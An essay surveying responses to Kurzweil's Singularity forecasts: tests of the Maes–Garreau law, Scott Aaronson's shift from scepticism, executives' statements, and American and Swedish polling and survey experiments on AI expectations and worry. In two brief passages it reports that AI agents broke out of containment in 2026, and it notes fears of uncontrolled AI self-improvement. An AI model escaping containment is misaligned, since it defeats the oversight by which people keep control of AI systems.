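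The resemblance to religion would probably exist whether or not the forecast was true. If a technology were about to cure ageing, people who feared death would be drawn to it, and some of them would sound like converts. Horgan pointed out that the support of clever people does not make the Singularity credible, just as the faith of clever Catholics does not make resurrection credible. He was right, but the fervour of believers does not make a claim false either. The fixed date looks much like prophecy, but without it nobody could check Kurzweil's forecast.

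Horgan's case ultimately rested on the argument that geneticists and neuroscientists kept discovering deeper complexity, and that medicine had gained little from the human genome ten years after its first draft. This was a good objection to Kurzweil's medical predictions, which have done badly. But it was as weak as Allen's complexity brake against his predictions about AI, because nobody had to understand the brain before building AI.

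### Just in time to be saved

A more specific version of the religious charge can be tested. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, who argued that the Singularity is always near, proposed the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people who predict a wonderful technology tend to date it to the last years in which they could still be alive to enjoy it. He named it after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In 1993 Maes had listed colleagues who publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and compared their dates with the years in which they would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Kelly that the years matched for every colleague. But AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that nobody kept the data. Kelly's own small search showed only that many people expected the Singularity within their lifetimes.

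Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on a much larger collection of predictions. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had found 257 predictions about AI published since 1950, and 95 of them implied a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. For 55 of them, he and Sotala could also estimate when the forecaster would die. If the law held, the predicted dates should have clustered around the forecasters' expected deaths, but only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, were within five years. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the sixty years around each forecaster's expected death, about 17 per cent would have fallen in that range, so the excess is small.

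Sotala worked for the Singularity Institute, which had an obvious interest in clearing forecasters of wishful thinking. But the rest of the paper is unflattering to them. It reports that predictions often differed by fifty years and that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years away, as it had been among predictions that had already failed. In the classic example, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI and later a Nobel laureate, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, still cites him as a warning. Twenty years is convenient for a forecaster of any age because it is near enough to make the work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove the prediction wrong soon.

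The paper's finding that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's was based on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how people had reached a prediction, not whether they were experts. Some people, including Kurzweil, were in both of the groups being compared. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and when Armstrong counted again, 54 per cent of the predictions from researchers working on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for people outside AI and futurism. This may be because people who think AGI is close are more likely to choose it as a career. The error does not affect the lifetime test, which did not use that column.

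AI Impacts also tested the law another way. If people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their lives, older forecasters should expect it much sooner than younger ones. In an edited version of the same collection, the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait was −0.017, or almost zero. AI Impacts cautioned that wishful thinking could still affect forecasts of mind uploading and the Singularity, because those might save people from death, whereas human-level AI by itself would not.

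Kurzweil's record gives some support to that suspicion. He will turn 81 in 2029, close to the age at which a man born when he was could expect to die, and 97 in 2045. He takes hundreds of supplements a day because medicine has to keep him alive until then if he is to see the Singularity. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By the time of his 2024 book, according to The New Republic, he expected this to begin this decade. He has kept his dates for AI and the Singularity fixed, while the forecast on which his own survival depends has slipped by almost twenty years.

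### Something to sell

Horgan also wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his own message or was "just spouting it" to sell things. With the physician Terry Grossman, Kurzweil had written a guide to "living well forever" and started Ray & Terry's Longevity Products, a company that sold supplements. He had also made a film of *The Singularity Is Near*, whose cast included the motivational speaker Tony Robbins, and was the subject of a documentary, *Transcendent Man*. IEEE Spectrum also mentioned his large speaking fees.

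Singularity University drew the most suspicion. Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis opened it in 2009 at NASA's Ames Research Center, with help from the founders of Google, to prepare leaders for accelerating change. Executives, doctors and investors competed for places on courses that cost up to 25,000 dollars. The NASA location and Google's backing made the idea respectable to a business audience, but critics such as Horgan saw Kurzweil as a businessman who charged people to hear that his predictions were true.

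Kurzweil has a financial reason to sound confident, which may have influenced how generously he graded his own predictions. But money doesn't explain the forecasts themselves, because he began publishing them in 1990, well before he sold supplements and courses. He takes the supplements himself and has bet $20,000 on his forecast for 2029. Horgan conceded that when they debated in 2008 Kurzweil "seemed all too sincere". Kurzweil is also an accomplished inventor, with a National Medal of Technology and a place in the National Inventors Hall of Fame, mostly for working machines.

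### Scott Aaronson changes his mind

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has left an unusually full record of dismissing the Singularity and later accepting it. After reading Kurzweil's 2005 book, he explained on his blog in 2008 why he was not going to worry about it. In *The Singularity Is Far* he called Kurzweil a humane idealist and agreed that death is bad, that there is nothing wrong with overcoming nature through technology, and that machines which argued wittily for their rights should get them. He simply didn't think any of it was near, and he gave five reasons for spending his time on other things:

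- Researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that they would have to settle before building human-level AI.
- The further away a goal is, the likelier it is that people will discover on the way that it was the wrong goal.
- Other clever people were already thinking about the Singularity, so he could contribute more elsewhere.
- The Doomsday Argument, a piece of statistical reasoning, made him wary of assuming a glorious future. It holds that a person alive today is unlikely to be among the very first humans, so there may not be many more to come.
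- His own work in AI had shown him an exciting field that was nowhere near its goal. If forced to guess, he would say "many more centuries or millennia".

Most of these are reasons for not working on the Singularity, and they could hold even if Kurzweil was right. Aaronson based his guess of centuries on the difficulty of the easier questions and his impression of the field. In the comments, Yudkowsky replied that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. He wrote that flight still looked fifty years away or impossible when it was only five years away. But Yudkowsky also insisted that Moore's law would not help with AI, and on that point Kurzweil turned out to be closer to the truth than either Yudkowsky or Aaronson.

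*No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) reproduces a comment in which Aaronson recalled thinking Kurzweil's hardware-based argument was "one of the stupidest theses I'd ever heard". He used to explain that computing cycles were not "magical pixie dust" and that finding out what to do with them might take centuries. Armstrong and Sotala had made the same objection. They distinguished grind, where steady work brings predictable progress, from insight, whose timing nobody can predict, and said that forecasts based on Moore's law work only if AI needs no new insights. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needed insight. Researchers did need new ideas to make neural networks work well, but these came within a few years of the hardware that made them useful, and the resulting systems have now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

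In December 2023, while he held a research post at OpenAI, Aaronson examined his mistake in *On being wrong about AI*. He named Kurzweil as one of the few who had foreseen what happened, but said that forecasts such as a Singularity around 2045 had seemed "so absurdly precise" that no sound method could have produced them. This was an understandable reaction, since scientists see false precision as a sign of a crank. He decided that his own error was to demand proof only from people who predicted dramatic change. When he said that AI might take thousands of years, he believed he was expressing extreme uncertainty, but in practice he had assumed that everything would stay much the same. Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, commented below the post that some of Kurzweil's predictions still struck him as wildly optimistic, but that they had been better than his own, so over time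 he leaned more towards Kurzweil.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson considered whether he had also dismissed the idea to fit in, because he was too much of "an academic conformist" to endorse anything that sounded "culty". He pointed to other things he had said in public as evidence against this. By then, social pressure could also discourage scepticism. Brooks, still a prominent sceptic, described a fear he had noticed in 2023 of being a "wimpy techno-pessimist" and looking stupid later.

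Aaronson dropped his last reservations in September 2026, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the flow of fluids that carries a million-dollar prize. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalled sceptical computer scientists saying, twenty years earlier, that they would panic when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved famous problems in mathematics. Both had now happened. "The Singularity has already started," he wrote, and "it's just wildly unevenly distributed", since he still had to unload the dishwasher. He granted that talk of AI doom sounded like an apocalyptic religion, but argued that accepting it now was like accepting Jesus after he had returned, because the evidence was on the front page and nobody had to take it on faith any more.

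Three weeks later OpenAI released results on 372 more problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove the conjecture for as long as he had known her. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) called the day of the release one of the biggest in mathematical history, although hardly anyone had yet understood the proofs and he knew of no direct practical use for them. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two classes of algebraic computation, VP and VNP, are different. Aaronson (2026) explained the next day, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, that mathematicians had regarded this problem since the 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP.

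Aaronson's change of mind carries weight because he held AI to a standard that sceptics had set before anyone could know the outcome. But it is limited evidence for Kurzweil. Aaronson works in one of the fields that AI has transformed most, and he uses "the Singularity" to mean that AI now surpasses people at important intellectual work and is improving quickly. He does not claim that nanorobots will connect human brains to the cloud by 2045. He also named Yudkowsky, not Kurzweil, as the person who had been right about the greatest challenge of the age.

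### "On the eve of the singularity"

Technology executives accepted the word "Singularity" well before most academics did. Bill Gates praised Kurzweil's books in the 2000s. In 2011 Time magazine published a long, respectful article about the Singularity, though its writer admitted to an "intellectual gag reflex" at the idea of superintelligent immortal cyborgs. Kurzweil's 2024 book opened with endorsements from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, and Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, titled a 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity".

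On 6 December 2026 Altman went further. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), published in Newsweek, reported that he had told a podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Altman expected AI to make nanobots and space elevators possible and to end the common cold. He was less sure that people could safely let AI improve itself without limit, and he wanted governments to restrict how fast and how far it did so. He did not think the restriction had to be permanent, because he expected people to get smarter too. That hope is close to Kurzweil's, but the danger Altman described is the intelligence explosion that Good and Vinge wrote about.

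Altman's use of the word shows that it no longer embarrasses people at the top of the industry, but it is weaker evidence that the event is near. He sells AI, as Kurzweil sold supplements, and predictions of enormous power may attract investors. Still, he was asking for limits on his own industry, and he can see unreleased models that outsiders cannot. Sanders notes that many researchers still doubt a fast takeoff because limits on computing power and energy, and the complexity of the real world, could hold it back.

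In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, the writer Stefan Schubert (2026) argued in May that people who distrust speculation once had good reason to reject forecasts of human-level AI within decades, because the best forecasts depended, like Kurzweil's, on debatable comparisons between computers and brains. He thinks the cautious position has changed because there are now direct measurements. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete was doubling every three months on METR's latest estimates, and AI companies' revenue was growing rapidly. Anyone who expects very long timelines has to believe that this growth will slow dramatically, and Schubert says they now carry the burden of proof. He acknowledged that economists disagreed. Those in one survey expected economic growth of only 3.5 per cent a year by 2050, even if AI outperformed the best humans at research and coding by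 2030. He suspected that they had not thought the scenario through.

Yarrow Bouchard, replying below the article, objected that revenue could come from a bubble, or from useful but narrow tools that never lead to AGI, and that critics have found serious faults in METR's method. Bouchard's main objection, an old one against Kurzweil, is that a trend will not necessarily continue, just as a driver who steps on the accelerator does not expect to pass the speed of light. Bouchard called it "mysticism" rather than empiricism to extend a curve without explaining what drives it.

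Bouchard is right that a forecast needs a cause as well as a curve, but a prediction that the curve is about to flatten also needs a cause. Events since May have not settled the matter. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 per cent in the third quarter, compared with 144 per cent in the second. That is a sharp slowdown, but at 47 per cent a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

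Other critics accept much of the evidence and still reject the movement. In *Mathocalypse* (Stewartson, 2026), the writer Jim Stewartson allowed that the AI proofs might be a valuable addition to human tools, but described the method as brute force, with swarms of chatbots trying combinations until something worked. That description fits poorly with Moshkovitz's first impression of the Unique Games proof, which she thought was badly written but built on a completely new and "bizarre" construction. Stewartson's deeper complaint is that a "techno-fascist accelerationist cult" controls the technology and treats each discovery as proof that humans are obsolete. Horgan also used the word "cult", but to explain why nobody should expect the Singularity, while Stewartson uses it to express worry about who is building the machines.

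## How much does the public expect, fear and attend to transformative AI?

The public's reaction to Kurzweil is harder to reconstruct than that of the scientists who dismissed him, who usually gave their reasons. In *At the Cusp of a New Epoch*, a 2024 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the journalist John Hawkins recalled Kurzweil's 2005 announcement that people should prepare to merge with smart machines, and wrote that "Folks shrugged." He gave no evidence for this, and most people had probably never heard the announcement.

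Kurzweil (2020) reported on his website, for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, that the book had sold 255,000 copies and appeared in 17 languages. That is impressive for a long book full of graphs, but even if every copy had gone to a different American adult, only about one adult in a thousand would have owned one. Films and magazine articles brought the idea to more people.

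Pollsters have asked many people about AI, but seldom about the Singularity itself. Most Americans say that AI is developing too fast, yet they rank other problems above it. This apparent contradiction comes partly from the questions pollsters ask.

### What an answer to a pollster means

Pollsters have to describe AI to people who may hardly have thought about it. Eileen Yam directs research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation. She told the 80,000 Hours podcast that she avoids even phrases like "AI recognises patterns in data", because her retired aunt would ask what data and patterns were.

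How a survey describes AI can change the answers. In early 2023 Monmouth University described AI to Americans as computers that can think for themselves, and only 9 per cent expected it to do more good than harm. In April Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a similar question, and 48 per cent expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's phrase had made people imagine hostile machines. Its own survey also offered more options between good and harm, which may be why far fewer of its respondents chose the middle.

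In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for GovAI, an AI governance research centre, and asked whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated. They randomly gave respondents a horizon of ten, twenty or fifty years, or none at all. The four groups' answers were statistically indistinguishable, and about a quarter of each group said they didn't know. People with a forecast in mind should have answered differently for ten years than for fifty, so many respondents were probably expressing a general feeling about automation.

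Some people also agree with almost any statement, out of politeness or haste. *Public Perception of AI* (Seth, 2024) describes a survey that the manufacturer 3M commissioned in the winter of 2023–24. The survey asked 10,000 adults in ten countries whether they agreed with statements about AI. Overall, 77 per cent agreed that AI would change the world as we know it, and the same share agreed that it needed heavy regulation. In China, about nine in ten agreed that AI needed heavy regulation, that it was a tool for solving problems, and that they could see themselves using it daily. These views are compatible, but when one country scores so high on all of them, a habit of agreeing may account for part of it. The 36 per cent across the ten countries who agreed strongly that AI would change the world are a better measure of conviction.

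When surveys ask for a probability, the response format can affect the answer. A slider that starts in the middle can make 50 per cent the easiest answer, while people filling in an empty box tend to give round numbers, so averages from the two formats may not be comparable.

Pollsters can also create opinions by leaving out a "not sure" option. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that included one, in which 63 per cent said "too quickly", 19 per cent "at about the right pace" and 2 per cent "too slowly", while 16 per cent were not sure. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September AP-NORC poll in which the figures were 64, 27 and 8 per cent, leaving almost nobody undecided. The majority for "too fast" was about the same in both polls.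 Opinion may have shifted in the seven months between them, but it looks as if people who would have said "not sure" chose one of the two milder answers.

In judging whether the public is apathetic, it matters most whether people were already worried before a pollster raised the subject. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and 46 per cent said "very" or "somewhat". Rethink Priorities pointed out that these people might have meant that extinction was likely, that it would be terrible, or that they felt anxious about it. It asked instead how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and 72 per cent said only a little or not at all.

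Fears about work show a similar gap. In late 2025 Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans, and 64 per cent feared that AI would cost jobs, according to the news site The Decoder. Pew had asked the 57 per cent of adults who rated AI's risk to society as high to explain why in their own words. Only 9 per cent of that group, or about 5 per cent of all adults, mentioned jobs.

### From newspapers to polls

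The longest record of attitudes to AI comes from newspapers. In a 2016 paper that Seth summarises, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz examined thirty years of coverage and found more optimism than pessimism overall. Hopes for AI and fears of losing control of it both grew over time. Because journalists choose what to print, the coverage shows what people could read about AI, which may differ from what they believed. Films may have influenced people as much as newspapers did. Yam noticed that many people who answered Pew's open question mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, films released decades before the first useful chatbot.

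In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, respondents estimated how likely each of fifteen global risks, including AI, was and how severe its impact would be. About 600 people judged each risk, except food crises, which about 1,100 judged. Higher impact scores meant a worse impact.

| Risk | Average likelihood | Average impact |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
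| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

AI tied with synthetic biology as the least likely of the fifteen, and only climate change had a lower impact score. The order is more informative than the percentages, because all fifteen averages fell between 45 and 69 per cent, as if people had started from 50 per cent and adjusted a little.

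Even the order of the risks depends on how vaguely they are described. The same survey asked how likely thirteen specific problems with AI were to affect large numbers of people around the world. Respondents rated every one more likely than "harmful consequences of AI", from 58 per cent for bias in criminal justice to 71 per cent for surveillance. Some may have understood a global risk to mean something more catastrophic. But a general category can hardly be less likely than any of its examples, so AI probably ranked low partly because the phrase didn't bring a specific harm to mind.

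Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults online in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release and after technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 67 per cent of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, and only 15 per cent thought this not at all likely. It also estimated that Americans supported a pause by 51 per cent to 25, and that 70 per cent wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

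Of these same respondents, 72 per cent worried little or not at all. When they had to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42 per cent chose nuclear war and 4 per cent chose AI. Only 9 per cent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, though 22 per cent thought so for fifty years. Worry was most closely linked to expecting AI to do more harm than good in general, and less closely to expecting extinction. It was linked least closely to expecting superhuman intelligence, so a person could accept the central premise of the Singularity without worrying about it.

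Rethink Priorities also checked whether people were hiding their fears to avoid seeming unhinged, by asking them what share of the population they thought considered extinction from AI moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13 per cent, a little above the 9 per cent who said so themselves, which suggests slight under-reporting at most. The poll did not measure daily worry about anything else, which is a bigger gap in the evidence because few people may worry daily about nuclear war either.

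*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2025) reports on the AIMS survey, which asked representative samples of Americans about AI in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. The median forecast was that sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, would arrive in five years. One in five respondents thought some AI systems were already sentient. This suggests that they understood the word loosely, so the five-year forecast may not mean that respondents expected radical change by 2028.

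### What Swedes expected in 2024

The most detailed evidence on what people expect, and when, comes from Sweden. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take part in a survey between June and October 2024. People could answer online, and those who did not respond received a paper questionnaire. About a quarter (1,026) replied. People with no interest in AI were probably less likely to reply, so the survey may understate indifference.

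Respondents first rated their own knowledge of AI on a four-point scale. They then said whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, how soon, with options from less than a year to more than twenty years. The table combines the responses for all the periods.

| AI will lead to | At some time | Within 10 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% | 57.3% | 22.1% |
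| A major increase in unemployment | 40.9% | 27.8% | 9.0% |
| A major improvement in living standards | 40.3% | 20.2% | 6.5% |
| A major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% | 27.8% | 12.9% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| Machines that do every kind of job as well as people | 28.4% | 13.1% | 4.8% |

These figures are shares of people, not probabilities. Someone who saw a 30 per cent chance of uncontrollable superintelligence would presumably have answered that AI would not lead to it, and so been counted among those who expect it never to happen. Similarly, the 72 per cent of Swedes who reject the idea that machines will do every job as well as people include doubters as well as people who think it impossible. The question's wording also makes doubt more likely. Grace and colleagues found that asking AI researchers about every occupation instead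 of every task can move their forecasts by decades.

Fewer than one Swede in twenty expected machines to match people at every job within five years, which is roughly what Kurzweil predicts for 2029. Of those who expected it to happen at all, 46 per cent thought it would take ten years or less, and only 19 per cent said more than twenty. These figures, from a table by Fors Connolly and colleagues, conflict with their summary, which states that respondents projected human-level AI more than twenty years ahead. Respondents differed more over whether it would happen than over when.

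More Swedes expected superintelligence beyond human control than expected machines that could do every job. These results are inconsistent if a superintelligence could do every job. Perhaps people believed that a machine could outwit humanity and still be a bad nurse or priest. They may also have answered the superintelligence question based on how uneasy AI made them feel.

Fors Connolly and colleagues then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers. They left out the question about jobs, because it describes a technical milestone that is neither good nor bad in itself, and found three groups:

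- Optimists made up 47 per cent. Almost all of them expected medical breakthroughs and 60 per cent expected better living standards, but only 21 per cent expected mass unemployment and 11 per cent uncontrollable superintelligence.
- Ambivalent people made up 42 per cent. Most of them (81 per cent) expected medical breakthroughs too, but about 70 per cent expected mass unemployment and damage to democracy, and 65 per cent expected uncontrollable superintelligence.
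- Sceptics made up 11 per cent. None of them expected better living standards, only a third expected medical breakthroughs, and few expected the harms.

Only the sceptics, the smallest group, resemble an indifferent public. People with higher education had 2.6 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, and people who rated their knowledge of AI highly had 2.8 times the odds. Optimists and the ambivalent did not differ in self-rated knowledge, so people who felt well informed were more likely to expect large effects but no more likely to agree on whether these would be good.

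Fors Connolly and colleagues thought that knowledge might be linked to the dates people gave, but they found a link for only one of the six developments. Among people who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, those with more knowledge expected it somewhat later. The correlation was 0.14, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in the dates. Age may explain some of this link, because older people rated their knowledge lower and also expected superintelligence sooner. Allowing for age would reduce the correlation to roughly 0.09, if age and knowledge were related in the same way among these respondents as in the whole sample. The study is therefore poor evidence that learning about AI makes people give later dates, especially since it relied on self-rated knowledge.

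### Ignorance and disbelief in 2026

Most Americans have heard of AI, and many have used it. Yam said that 95 per cent of adults had heard or read at least a little about it. Narrative Strategies (2026), a consultancy, asked 1,033 registered voters in June what they had recently seen, read or heard about. Forty-eight per cent had come across "a lot" about AI, and 36 per cent had about health care costs. The sample was not random, but a gap that large suggests that AI was getting plenty of attention. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51 per cent in April 2025 to 38 per cent that November.

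People can hear about AI without forming a view of where it is going. When Pew asked adults whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, a third said they were not sure. Yam compared this group to undecided voters, who may make up their minds when events force them to.

Disbelief explains more of the apparent calm, but it is narrower than Kurzweil's complaints suggest. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the American public with Anthropic's staff, most of whom expect very rapid progress. The samples were 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees in August 2026, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary that also gives some of the averages.

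| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of my working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less (people who use it at work) | 26% | 59% |

The public's expectations are high, though lower than the staff's. Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model. The public's answers implied median growth of 5.4 per cent in 2030, well above the usual rate of recent decades. The staff's answers implied 17.1 per cent, close to the 20 per cent that Nordhaus would call a singularity.

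Almost four in ten Americans expect AI to make a Nobel-worthy discovery within about four years, but only one worker in twenty expects it to be able to do most of their own job. People seem to believe the forecast without seeing how it would affect their own lives. Their answers could also be reasonable, because a chemist's reasoning may be easier to automate than a plumber's manual work, and Anthropic's staff mostly do the kind of work AI does best. The staff also have a financial interest in AI's success, but they may simply have seen more of what it can do, as their larger time savings suggest.

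In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in each, so the groups did not disagree about how the economy works. Persuading the public that AI was about to become much more capable would therefore probably make people more worried about jobs too.

In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. When Pew asked whether people make AI out to be a bigger or smaller deal than it is, 36 per cent of adults said the descriptions were about right and another 36 per cent said people were making too little of it, which fits poorly with the claim that the public is indifferent.

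### More worry than hope

Optimism could also explain why people seem calm. It was common in Sweden in 2024, but it does not fit the United States in 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52 per cent of adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 9 per cent felt more excited and 37 per cent felt both equally. The concerned share had risen from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025, then barely changed during a year of rapid AI progress. The survey came before AI agents escaped containment and solved famous mathematical problems in the autumn, so it does not capture reactions to those events.

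Optimism is much more common among specialists. Pew put similar questions to more than 5,000 adults and about 1,000 AI experts.

| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive impact on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will harm me personally | 15% | 43% |

Yam warned that people who make a living from AI may be inclined to think well of it, and that those who expected it to do harm may have left the field. Both groups had little confidence that companies or the government would control it properly.

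The public also fears different things from those forecasters write about. Among adults who rated the risk to society as high, 27 per cent cited the erosion of human abilities and relationships. One of them, a schoolteacher, feared that children would never struggle with a problem for themselves. The next most common reason was inaccurate information, at 18 per cent, while 17 per cent, or about one in ten of all adults, mentioned losing control of AI. Many people who might seem inattentive to a researcher expecting an intelligence explosion are paying attention to more immediate effects of AI, such as how it changes their children's homework.

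People often have both hopes and fears about AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that interviewees in 159 countries rarely fell into hopeful and fearful camps. A lawyer in Israel valued AI for reviewing contracts but wondered whether they were losing the ability to read without it. The interviewees were all users of Anthropic's product who had agreed to talk, so they do not represent the world. But random samples show something similar. For example, two-fifths of Swedes expected both medical breakthroughs and serious harm. If such people are asked whether they are optimists, their answer depends on whether the question brings to mind their hopes or their fears.

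### A worry that ranks below others

The American surveys best support the last kind of non-response, concern without much action. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans held that view in AP-NORC's September poll of 2,140 adults. Other pollsters have also found majorities in both parties, and 71 per cent of all respondents agreed in a May poll by YouGov (2026). In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and almost as many wanted it to protect workers.

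Survey respondents can call every issue on a list a high priority, so the answers look different when polls compare AI with other problems. In May, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Shepard, 2026) reported Pew's findings on the country's problems, among which the three in the title stood out. Shortly before the November elections, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported Gallup's finding that voters cared most about the economy, health care and the war with Iran. AI was not among the leading issues in either poll, although voters had heard more about it than about health care costs.

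These results show that AI ranked below the top issues in 2026, but not whether its rank is rising. Gallup's long-running open question about the most important problem facing the country is a stricter test, because people have to think of AI themselves. A steady rise in the share who name AI would be the clearest sign that concern about it had become a priority.

AI can also rank low because people who worry about it name a different issue. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI may tell a pollster that the economy is the main issue. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his greatest concern about AI was losing his work, and that he could picture driverless trucks running day and night on the motorway he uses. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) found that 27 per cent of workers feared technology would make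 their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. General concern about AI had barely changed over a similar period, so fear seems to be growing where people can see how AI would affect them.

People who are worried about AI may also see no useful way to act on it. They can refuse to use it, but one person's refusal would not slow its development and might put them at a disadvantage at work. NORC found that the share of workers who used AI daily in their jobs rose from 15 to 23 per cent between April and November 2025. Voting may not seem much more useful. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of the way President Trump was handling AI, but only 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the issue and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent trusted neither. A voter who trusts neither party on AI might care a great deal about it and still choose a candidate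 based on another issue, such as the price of medicine.

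## Does being told that change is near alter what people think?

People may rank AI low because they think its largest effects are decades away. If so, warning them that those effects are close should make them worry more and want more government action. Several researchers have tested this with survey experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read different texts and then answer the same questions. Campaigners have also tested which warnings work best, usually with weaker methods.

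### Three dates for the same forecast

The most direct test is in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The predicted date for this "transformative AI" was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group, the control, read no timeline.

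Respondents then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies, including a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. On this theory, a threat two years away should feel more real and cause more worry than one 36 years away.

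Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of the policies, according to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's article. UC Merced's press release about the study, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), contradicts itself on this point. It states that shorter timelines made respondents slightly more anxious about their jobs, and later that only the 2060 version raised worry significantly. The abstract agrees with the later statement. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast and compared them with the control group, they found more concern but no change in support for the policies. So reading that machines might replace workers made people a little more concerned, whatever the date. The 2030 version, which was close to Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, had no special effect.

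The 2060 result does not show that a distant forecast worries people more than a near one, because two effects of almost the same size can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance.

The sample was too small to reliably detect small effects. If the four groups were equal, each had 610 people, and the difference between two group averages had a margin of error of about 0.11 standard deviations. That is between five and six percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, so the experiment would probably have missed a true effect of four points. The study is good evidence that a nearer date does not change opinion dramatically, but it does not rule out a smaller effect.

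Zhang had found much the same before ChatGPT existed. *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) summarises three experiments, which Zhang published in full in 2022. Making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it, or reduce their opposition to globalisation.

The evidence for the theory behind the prediction has also weakened. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, multiple laboratories tested the theory on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. They estimated the effect of distance in time at between almost nothing and 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment. Menon and Zhang's result may therefore reflect a weakness in the general psychological theory more than anything specific to AI.

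### What one paragraph cannot test

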